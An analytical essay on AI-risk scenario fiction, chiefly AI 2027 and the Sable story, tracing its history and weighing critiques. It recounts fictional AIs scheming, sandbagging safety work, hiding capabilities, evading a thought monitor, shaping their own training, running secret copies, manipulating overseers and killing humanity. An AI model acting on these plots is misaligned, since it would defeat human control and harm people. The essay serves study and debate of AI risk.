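# Fictional scenarios in the case for AI risk: how they argue, how they mislead, and whether they change minds

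## What scenario fiction about AI risk is and where it came from

Scenario fiction about AI risk is a loose name for invented stories, mostly about the near future, that people write to argue about what advanced artificial intelligence could do to the world. Some of the most widely read arguments on the subject take this form. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build an AI far more capable than people, every human being will die. The middle of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable and the fictional company that makes it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, calls this part a "specific sci-fi story".

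A book meant to persuade its readers gives fiction this much room partly because the event it describes has not happened. A seismologist warning a city council can describe an earlier earthquake, but there is no earlier AI takeover to describe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing systems do sometimes use what limited ability they have to undermine human control. But this evidence is partial. It concerns separate component abilities and does not show that current systems could cause the whole disaster, so anyone describing the full sequence has to invent the rest.

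### Three terms

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Misalignment usually involves no malice. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, imagined a company that trains a chatbot to keep users engaged and measures engagement by the average length of a conversation. The chatbot starts stalling, without malice and without being programmed to, because the developers rewarded long conversations when they wanted engaged users. When the developers notice, they change the measure.

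*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, a supermarket chain might hand its ordering, pricing and payroll to an AI, let go the staff who did that work, and then find that the system runs the business badly. The managers would like to switch it off, but no one left knows how to fill the shelves without it. Published definitions differ slightly on the threshold. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explicitly covers both control that AI systems actively undermine and control that people give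 up passively, as the supermarket did. Fiction heavily favours active undermining because it makes a better plot. It also tends towards extinction, although a permanent loss of control need not end that way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for outcomes ranging from dystopia to a humanity that survives on the margins.

*Superintelligence* means an AI that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, as reproduced on the forum LessWrong. Chess is an example of such superiority in a single field. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), reports that two grandmasters used the same words about playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: "It's like a wall coming at you." A superintelligence would be that hard to compete with in engineering, law, salesmanship and military planning as well.

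Misalignment, superintelligence and loss of control do not imply one another. A weak chatbot can be misaligned, and a superintelligence could in principle do exactly what its makers hoped. Most of the stories combine misalignment with superintelligence to reach loss of control.

### Four kinds of work

Works about dangerous machines differ a good deal in what their writers are claiming, even if all of them can be called science fiction. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the writer wrong.

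Someone who writes a novel, play or film to entertain claims almost nothing about how real machines will behave. Isaac Asimov's robot stories are the classic case. Asimov, as Barrat puts it, "was generating plot lines, not trying to solve safety issues", though people still cite his Three Laws of Robotics as if they were a proposal for governing machines. His stories had to hold a reader's interest, which they could do without predicting how real robots would behave.

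A parable is a short invented story that illustrates a principle, with no claim that its events could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares open their chapters with parables. In *The end is nigh*, an unfriendly review for the *Spectator*, James Ball (2025) describes one about alien birds that keep stones in their nests, which takes six pages to explain that an intelligent AI might have different values from ours. Since the parable doesn't claim that such birds exist, the sensible objection to it would be that AI does not resemble them in the respect that matters.

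The Sable story is an illustrative scenario. A scenario is a specific, dated or ordered story of how the future might go, offered as one possibility among many. In *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction". Each of their choices may look plausible alone, they say, but just a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They do predict the ending, and argue in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the supplement, that an endpoint is predictable when almost all paths lead to it, even if no one can say which path the world will take. So showing that one step in the story is far-fetched doesn't refute their claim. A critic would have to show that many of the other paths lead somewhere else, which is much harder, and some critics think this is an unfair demand.

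Some scenarios are also forecasts. They make claims about the future, with a probability or a range, that readers can check against events. The main example is *AI 2027*, which a small group named the AI Futures Project published online in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, through dated episodes. The group writes, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and includes figures that anyone can compare with those of real companies and markets. In 2026, for instance, OpenBrain's revenue is $35 billion and the stock market rises 30 percent.

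Even so, the dates in *AI 2027* are easy to misread. In November 2025 the team added a note on when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across the board. At publication, 2027 had been their *modal* year, the single most likely one, but their *medians*, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Someone might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still not reach even odds until 2029. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the writers, Lifland said they aimed to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. Risk management handbooks tend to separate forecasting from scenario planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, has one entry for forecasting,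 which uses past and present data to estimate what will probably happen, and another for scenario planning, which works through plausible futures to see how risks would arise. *AI 2027* is an attempt to do both in one text, and a fair amount of the argument about it comes from readers who noticed only one of them.

### From Rossum's robots to OpenBrain

The worry that machines could take control is older than the computer. The machines in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) never take control, but according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Alan Turing cited the book the one time he wrote about losing control to machines. The plot that lasted came from the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots") was published in 1920 and first performed in January 1921. In the play, artificial workers rebel against their makers and wipe out humanity. It gave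 English the word "robot", and by 1923 it had been translated into thirty languages.

In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), engineers order a robot to fetch a substance that is dangerous to it. The law that it must obey orders conflicts with the law that it must protect itself, so the robot walks in circles until the engineers risk their own lives to break the deadlock. Asimov wrote the story for fun, but the robot fails because of its instructions rather than any grudge, which is much closer to what researchers now mean by misalignment than Čapek's uprising is.

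A piece of non-fiction turned this material into something people could use in an argument. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. A story built on Good's reasoning can make the machine dangerous without making it hate people.

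Barrat, whose title echoes Good's phrase, opened *Our Final Invention* with such a story. Scientists watch an AI, the "Busy Child", rewrite its own program. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 percent more intelligent, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. With compounding, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days, but the 3 percent figure is made up. At the end of the story, Barrat says he meant it to warn readers that AI could drive humanity extinct. He was also uneasy about his method. He calls it a fallacy to expect a homicidal machine like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Skynet in the *Terminator* films, because that projects human motives onto software. Yet he also asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice and to plan an escape, then concedes that playing the AI's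 part as though it were a person puts us at a huge disadvantage. Later writers have not really solved this problem, because a story needs a character and readers will attribute human feelings to it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) begins with a parable, "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows", in which some sparrows decide that an owl would be a great help with nest-building and set off to find an egg. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg is hard enough for now. Bostrom used the fable to make a point about which job should come first, and he left it unfinished because nobody knows how it ends.

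Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, began *Life 3.0* (2017) with a longer tale, which *Nautilus* printed as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, builds a self-improving AI named Prometheus and uses it to earn money, then to buy up the news media, and finally to take power from the world's governments. Unusually for this literature, the AI stays confined throughout the printed tale, and everyone outside the team loses control to a handful of humans. Tegmark wanted the story to start a debate about which future people would choose, and he closes by asking readers whether something like it could happen and whether they would want it to.

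Earlier writers had all known their endings in advance, but Kokotajlo worked forward from the present in his August 2021 post, *What 2026 looks like*. "Most stories are written backwards," he complained, because the author picks an ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point. He wrote an account of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year to 2026. He admired the "tales of doom" by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, but wanted the dates and numbers that Christiano had left out. He hoped the exercise would teach him and his colleagues something about which futures were plausible, and he said it taught him "how little I know about the future". He expected the world to diverge from his account quickly, but added that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should first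 produce an equally detailed account that they had written in 2021.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern returned to the short story in 2022 with *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*. The story was meant to help readers imagine a sudden AI takeover based only on techniques and trends researchers already knew about, and to make the machine learning of the day look strange again. In the plot, the AI comes across stories about an evil AI in its training text, concludes that the description fits its own situation, and begins to behave like the AI in those stories.

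By then Kokotajlo was supposed to be writing about the years after 2026. He joined OpenAI instead, then left. According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the promised sequel. The team kept the forward method, writing *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it livelier. Besides accuracy, the team's stated purpose was to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading, and they promised prizes for the best rival scenarios.

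Yudkowsky already had a large following as a storyteller from his very long Harry Potter fan fiction. He and Soares wanted the Sable story to tie together the abstract arguments in the first part of the book and to make the danger feel real to people who need to picture something before they believe it. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they acknowledge that they set the story close to the present because that is easier to write, and that they would have liked to tell ten stories, or a hundred. They say the real future will be full of odd details that no reader would believe, so their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They insist that their case rests on the arguments rather than the story. Much as Kokotajlo did, they invite unconvinced readers to write their own equally detailed story in which everything goes well.

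### Three views of such fiction

Defenders of these works say that a story makes an argument clearer and easier to test, because the writer has to commit to particulars that an abstract argument can leave vague. Critics reply that parables and invented AIs persuade people without giving them reasons. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes this objection. Others object less to the form than to where it directs attention. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, for example, argues that talk of machines taking over the world makes the harm AI already does look like a minor, short-term matter.

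## What happens in AI 2027 and in the Sable story

Both stories begin with a company that trains an AI but cannot check what goals the training gave it. In *AI 2027*, the trouble builds over more than two years, through steps that mostly look sensible to the people taking them, and the company catches the AI scheming while people could still switch it off. In the Sable story, the decisive change happens during a single sixteen-hour run, and nobody notices. Each plot step stands for a claim about real AI, and some of those claims are much better supported than others.

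### OpenBrain automates its own research

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They order burritos and open spreadsheets, but they make enough mistakes that people joke about them on social media. Coding agents do better. They take instructions over a workplace chat program and sometimes save a programmer days of work. This first step requires only that AI keeps improving along trends already visible in early 2025, and that companies find uses for it even though it is unreliable.

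OpenBrain, a company the team invented to avoid singling out a real one, then builds the biggest data centres in the world. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. Its leaders concentrate on AIs that speed up AI research, because they want to stay ahead of their American rivals and of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. AI 2027 thus gives Good's intelligence explosion a commercial motive, claiming that companies will automate their own research first because a lead there speeds up everything else.

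AI 2027 measures the intelligence explosion with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so when the multiplier reaches 10, overall progress is only about five times as fast as normal.

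| System | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | The team's guess about its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5, later 2 | Tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly what OpenBrain intended |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not scheming |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Misaligned and scheming against OpenBrain |
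| Agent-5 | November 2027, in one ending only | None given | Serves Agent-4 |

OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to memorise and reason about the Spec, a document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The researchers then can't tell whether the training worked. Agent-1 usually behaves honestly, which is equally consistent with it having become honest and with it being honest only about things the researchers can check. To find out which is true, they would have to read its goals from inside the network, and nobody knows how. Everything that goes wrong later depends on this inability to tell whether the training worked. It is also one of the scenario's less speculative claims, since it described the actual state of research when AI 2027 was written.

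During 2026 China's government brings its best AI researchers into one effort under DeepCent, which has far fewer chips than the Americans. In the United States the job market for junior programmers collapses, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped the company. OpenBrain keeps the model private and uses it for research, so from here on the public knows less and less about what AI can do. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2. AI 2027 uses these episodes to argue that a government with a rival close behind comes to treat caution itself as a danger. The theft makes it harder for anyone in Washington to argue for slowing down.

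Agent-3 follows in March, thanks to two breakthroughs. Until then, AIs had worked through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in English, a bit like a person with no short-term memory who has to keep notes. A written token (a word or piece of a word) carries about 17 bits of information, while the lists of numbers that a network passes between its layers can carry over a thousand times more. The first breakthrough lets Agent-3 feed those numbers back to itself, and the team calls the result "neuralese" because people can't read it. The second is a training loop. OpenBrain gives a model a long time to find a better answer than it could give at once, trains a new model to produce that answer immediately, and repeats the process with the new model.

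OpenBrain now runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because extra programming helps less and less when other parts of the work can't keep up. Details like this make the scenario more careful than its reputation suggests. AI 2027 also admits that the first AIs to automate research may still reason in mostly readable English rather than neuralese, in which case the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

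In April OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to be honest. At first it sometimes makes up data, but it does so less often as training goes on. The company can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. This illustrates a general claim about training, that a system learns to look good if its judges can reward only what looks good to them. By July OpenBrain has released a cheaper version of Agent-3. It is a huge commercial success but unpopular with the public, and 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the company.

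Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human speed. Training has made it want to succeed at tasks and advance research, and it treats the rest of the Spec much as a chief executive treats regulations he wants repealed. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this is a very human way to describe software, and a footnote in the PDF edition invites readers who object to the word "understands" to read it as "behaves as if it understands".

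Agent-4 does not try to escape, because OpenBrain has already put it in charge of the company's security and of designing its own successor, so it gains more by staying. AI 2027 differs here from most stories about dangerous machines, and it implies that a misaligned AI may look exactly like a very good employee.

OpenBrain catches it anyway. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test its successor, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety work, as if they had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Neither clue proves anything, and the probes are known for false alarms, but the human safety researchers write a memo about them. In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and government officials join company leaders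 on an Oversight Committee. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. *AI 2027* claims that evidence of misalignment will be ambiguous and that the people who judge it will be afraid of losing a race.

### Two endings, two votes apart

The reader now chooses between two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue with Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so humanity's fate depends on two members switching their votes.

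In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to have one goal, keeping the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then wins over the committee, the White House and the military, mainly by being extremely useful. The team deliberately gave it no hypnotic power of persuasion, and says the plot would work as written even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. China, frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

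In 2028 Agent-5 runs much of the economy well. People mock safety advocates because the disasters they kept predicting haven't happened. Each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both governments hand over special zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs arrange what looks to humans like a peace treaty. It replaces them both with Consensus-1, a successor the AIs designed together to serve only their own interests. By mid-2030 the robot economy needs the land that people live on, and Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

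According to the story, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control, about two and a half years before the deaths. The ending therefore implies that people can lose control long before anyone notices, and that years without trouble are weak evidence about an AI clever enough to wait. The second point is logically sound but awkward to argue with, because good behaviour is equally consistent with a safe AI and a dangerous one that is waiting. Telling them apart would require some way of seeing inside the system.

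In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, questions them separately, and catches them telling contradictory stories. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot for long because researchers can read its reasoning. It makes research only 20 times as fast, compared with the 70 times that Agent-4 could manage by then. Researchers use Safer-1's reasoning to work out where the training went wrong and correct the problem in Safer-2, which helps them build Safer-3 and Safer-4. The ending makes the optimistic claim that researchers can solve alignment if they can read the AI's reasoning and get a little time.

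The slowdown ending delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. OpenBrain still loses its lead, and wins it back because the President uses emergency powers to close rival American projects and sell it most of their chips. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The committee that controls the AIs now consists of ten to twenty executives and officials. It could choose the next president but decides to keep the election mostly fair. People get cures for many diseases, a basic income and rockets to other planets, under a world government that the United States clearly controls. AI 2027 also uses this ending to claim that making an AI perfectly obedient doesn't settle whom it obeys.

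Readers have less reason to treat the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* as a forecast than the race ending. The team wrote the race ending first, working forward from the present. They say in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder to write because this time they were trying to reach a good outcome. Kokotajlo had complained about this backwards method in 2021.

It is not a recommendation either, as the team states in a box just before the vote. Their recommendation came later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Thomas Larsen, one of the team, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The team has also revised the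 plot. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain no longer dominates, and two American competitors trail it by only a month, to match the state of the industry at the start of 2026.

### Sable's sixteen hours

In the book, a company named Galvanic has just finished training Sable. (Alexander, who reviewed the book before its release, calls the company DeepAI.) Sable differs from earlier AIs in three ways. It has a long-term memory more like a person's. It reasons mainly in lists of 16,384 numbers rather than in words, a method *AI 2027* calls neuralese. It also follows a "parallel scaling law", meaning it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the YouTube channel AI in Context published alongside its own retelling of the story, quotes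 the book's explanation that the machines are less like 200,000 people talking than "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn".

Galvanic sets Sable to work on hard mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out. It gives Sable 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, for sixteen hours. Each chip produces a hundred lists of numbers per second, for a total of over a trillion. If each list stood for a single English word, a person reading 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to read them all. The arithmetic vividly illustrates the claim that people can't supervise thinking on this scale by looking at it, especially when it isn't in a human language.

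Galvanic is a fairly careful company. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they wrote it that way to give Sable a challenge. Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape or to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors its thoughts for signs of either. These precautions all worked on earlier models. During the run, though, Sable thinks for so long about how to think that its concepts change, somewhat as scientific language moved away from folk explanations. In the new concepts, the forbidden ideas no longer look like the ones Galvanic trained it to avoid, and the smaller AI raises no alarm. The claim is that developers can test a safeguard only on AIs too weak to defeat it, and learn whether it holds against a stronger one when they first rely on it. The failure of Galvanic's safeguards is probably the step in the story that matters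 most to the book's case.

Sable then solves a few of the problems in a way that will make the next day's training reinforce its new aims. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. The episode illustrates two claims. An AI that understands its own training may be able to influence it, and it may hide what it can do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Sable's influence on its training to a much cruder attempt by Anthropic's Claude in 2024.

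Galvanic never meant to release the full Sable, but the smaller version it sells to the public has inherited the same aims. Copies working for different customers begin to cooperate, and soon a large copy is running on rented computers that nobody at Galvanic knows about. It steals money to pay for them and recruits people, including some who think Sable is their boyfriend. It also secretly sabotages rival companies' work and makes sure that Galvanic's next models are more Sables. These scenes illustrate the claim that an AI in wide use has so many ways to gain resources that blocking any one of them achieves little.

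For a while Sable stops short of superintelligence because it doesn't know how to make a smarter successor share its aims, the same kind of alignment problem that Agent-4 has. It also can't kill everyone yet, because people run the power stations. It needs much more computing power and a world that depends heavily on it, and it gets both by releasing a virus. Infected people notice a mild cold at most, but later develop cancer. Governments and companies, desperate for treatments, give Sable huge numbers of chips and put AI into the jobs that sick workers have left. The treatments work, but the virus keeps mutating, so people can never risk turning the AI off. An old objection is that an AI would be foolish to destroy the people who maintain it, and the story answers it by having Sable wait until it can do without them.

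Eventually Sable solves its alignment problem and becomes superintelligent. Once it has enough robots to maintain its machines, it no longer needs people. They die either because Sable kills them or because its factories make the planet uninhabitable, for instance by releasing enough heat to boil the oceans. The final claim is that a superintelligence with large projects and no particular wish to keep humans alive is enough to cause their extinction, even if it doesn't hate them.

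### How the two works say what they are

*AI 2027* looks like a forecast from the first page. Its headings are dates, and a dashboard of statistics changes as the reader scrolls. In the PDF, a small chart appears in the margin at the start of each chapter. Notes add figures to the prose, such as a predicted score of 65 percent for the "stumbling" agents of mid-2025 on a test of basic computer tasks. Separate forecasts on computing power, security, timelines, AI goals and takeoff speed underlie the story.

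The forecast for Agent-3 shows how these supports work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured the length of the coding tasks that AIs could complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for them. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The team calculated that if the doubling kept speeding up, AIs would by March 2027 complete software tasks that take people years, with an 80% success rate. To date the later steps, the team instead estimated how long human researchers would need for each one on their own, then shortened that time according to how much AI would help. If people needed four years and AI made the work ten times as fast, the step would take about five months. Small errors in the early estimates of AI's speedup therefore affect all the later dates.

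The team acknowledges this. In a box at the end of 2026, it warns that everything beyond that point is much less certain and that the pace through 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster. It admits in the PDF's introduction that "much of this is guesswork". In his own introduction, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo hopes that the story will "rhyme with reality". But the layout makes the dates more prominent than the caveats. A reader sees "September 2027" in large type and has to open a box to learn how unsure the team is about it. At publication, the team members' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which ranged from 2028 to 2035, were in a footnote. The team later moved them to the foreword to make its views clearer.

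The Sable story has no dated timeline or charts. Part II of the book is titled "One Extinction Scenario", according to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the events take place in an unspecified near future. The authors repeat that it is only an example and often point out other things Sable could have done. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely exasperated magazine review, acknowledges that they are careful to do this. The numbers in the story, such as the 200,000 chips, convey how much thinking is going on. They can't be scored as forecasts, and the authors don't offer them for that purpose.

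### Scott Alexander's objection

Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, but he co-wrote it. In his *Book Review* he says he joined because he thought the team had found a way to write about superintelligence that didn't sound like bad science fiction. His model is *The Martian*, where everything feels eerily normal given the technology, rather than *Star Wars*.

Alexander counts the dullness of *AI 2027* as a virtue by that standard. An AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, the company releases it for the usual reasons, and people give it control of the economy because that makes money. Sable, by contrast, has to save itself within sixteen hours, smuggle its aims into a consumer product, set up a secret copy in North Korea and start a pandemic. Each twist gives the reader another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy. Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still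 answering critics from around 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI to the internet or let it near a factory. Sable has to gain power through hacking and a virus, but Alexander thinks real companies would compete to hand it over.

His more serious complaint is about parallel scaling. As far as he knows, nothing like it exists. It moves the story from the world moderates expect, where many AIs improve slowly, to the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect, where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous overnight. If they think the technique is likely, he argues, they should defend it at length, because it is what divides them from everyone else. If they don't, he sees no reason to include it except to "rig the game in their favor".

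This criticism is fair, but *AI 2027* isn't as dull as he suggests. It has spies, a whistleblower and a secret pact between machines, and it closes with bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, sitting in offices and approving of everything. It also relies on convenient inventions of its own, such as neuralese, which arrives in March 2027, just when people have to lose sight of what the AI is thinking for the plot to work. The team does at least argue for neuralese and say what would change without it. The strangest scenes in *AI 2027* also come late, after people have given up control for ordinary reasons, whereas Sable's strangest step comes near the beginning and the rest of the plot depends on it.

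### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a jump

*Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the supplement, says the story was meant to depict an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable could have reached superintelligence at once, skipping a whole chapter. The authors thought this entirely plausible but expected readers to find it less so.

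They cite history as their reason for taking sudden leaps seriously. On 6 August 1945 the world learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. In 2021 experts were saying that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. These examples show that technology can surprise the public, but they are weaker evidence that it can surprise its own developers, as it does in the story. The physicists at Los Alamos had spent years working towards the bomb, and OpenAI had been selling access to ChatGPT's predecessors since 2020.

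The essay "Sharp Left Turn" makes a more theoretical argument. Alexander refers his readers to it, though he admits he has never really understood the position. Roughly, it argues that an AI's abilities may at some point start to carry over to all sorts of new problems, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. Sable's change of concepts during the run dramatises this. Parallel scaling is therefore less arbitrary than it looks to Alexander, but the story illustrates the theory and can't support it.

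The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says the story doesn't need a jump, and sketches other ways it could have begun. In one, there is never a breakthrough, and AI spreads slowly through the economy. It often does things nobody asked for, and people find patches and workarounds. Things are mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could push humans aside if they tried. That opening is much closer to *AI 2027* than the published one is.

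### Sable without the inventions

The video channel AI in Context ran something like an experiment on this question. The channel belongs to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, and had already made a very popular film of *AI 2027*. When it announced the new video, AI in Context explained that the team liked that scenario but wanted to go through a whole argument for worrying about loss of control at least once. They chose the Sable story as the frame, though they didn't agree with everything in the book.

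AI in Context had forty minutes, so some of the video's changes to the story just save time. In the book, for example, the pandemic comes in several waves and Sable faces a long list of mathematics problems. Other changes bring Sable closer to existing systems. In the video, it reasons in ordinary tokens and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. It also retrains itself directly, while the book's Sable subtly shapes the training that Galvanic will do. The video leaves out the parallel scaling law, the long-term memory and the unproved Riemann hypothesis. AI in Context says that none of these changes is a criticism of the book's realism. It wanted to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough without major breakthroughs in design.

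The plot still works after all these cuts, which answers half of Alexander's complaint. Whatever parallel scaling is for, the rest of the story can happen without it. The retelling does need an AI with aims its makers didn't intend, the ability to conceal those aims, and some way to act outside the company. It also needs a reason for people to keep depending on the AI until it can do without them. That reason could be a pandemic or, as in *AI 2027*, profit.

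Some of the cuts create problems for the plot. Once Sable thinks in words, someone could read them, and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* everybody survives because people can read the AI's reasoning. A version with ordinary tokens therefore has to explain why nobody at the company reads the right ones in time. The explanation might be that there is too much to read, since even in *AI 2027* people can check only a small fraction of what Agent-3 writes and leave the rest to weaker AIs. Cutting events can also remove the reasons for the ones that remain. A viewer who commented under the channel's announcement praised the production but couldn't work out how Sable stopped its competitors, or what the virus was for.

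The sudden jump matters most to the book's demand for an immediate worldwide ban. The Argument's reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could defeat us, and compares human plans to contain one to five-year-olds plotting a cookie raid. But the reviewer calls the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the book's argument, and notes that much depends on it, because if that can happen, nobody can safely wait for proof of danger. Without the jump, there would be time for warnings, and the case for acting now would have to rest on the fear that people will see them and carry on anyway. This happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where six of the ten members of OpenBrain's committee vote to continue despite having the memo in front of them.

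## The case for scenarios: a story exposes assumptions that an abstract argument hides

When AI in Context took the inventions out of the Sable story, the channel learned which parts the plot didn't need. Defenders of scenarios think that writing one usually shows the writer which assumptions the plot depends on. In an abstract argument, a writer can claim that companies will race or that governments will step in without saying how. To turn that claim into a story, the writer has to decide which official steps in, in which month, under what law, and what everybody else does the next day.

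### What the writer finds out

Kokotajlo has often made this case. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 podcast, the journalist Jasmine Sun asked him about scenarios as a method for both "truth-seeking and advocacy". He argued, much as he had in 2021, that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its authors aren't trying to represent reality. He said scenarios are worth writing partly to communicate, but also because "you actually learn things from doing it".

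In one of his examples, writing year by year in 2021 made him ask how chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give a dull official answer, that users would complain, and that the companies would then have to restore some personality. In another, while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a selfish reason to call for regulation. Both observations are about incentives and could be right even if the scenarios around them turned out badly wrong.

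Writing can also expose a contradiction. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), a podcast by Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo said that many people, himself included, had tried to write down their vague sense of the future and found that it was "actually just incoherent". He and Lifland sometimes ask a group to spend a couple of hours writing out the next few decades of AI. Several participants listed the advances they expected soon, wrote the equivalent of "dot, dot, dot", and put superintelligence 15 years later. When they couldn't think what would take 15 years, they moved their forecasts earlier.

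This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The workshops can't show whether participants spotted a real gap in their thinking or found a fast future more believable because they had just spent two hours imagining one. It would be interesting to know how many found a fast future less believable after trying to explain who would build all the robot factories.

### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project, describes how to test a policy by writing a scenario. The writer tries to produce a plausible history in which somebody adopts the policy and the world is better for it. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each government, company and official has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country in the story keeps a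 promise that it would gain by breaking, the writer has to explain why or change the story.

Some proposals have no content. The post calls these "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody would object to. Others depend on a bad analogy. A politician might promise retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, because workers replaced by machines in the past moved to new jobs. Suppose AI does all office work and the office workers retrain as electricians. How many electricians does a country need? How long will it be before automated researchers solve robotics and the electricians are out of work too? Unlike the power loom, a general AI could also take over the jobs that displaced workers move into.

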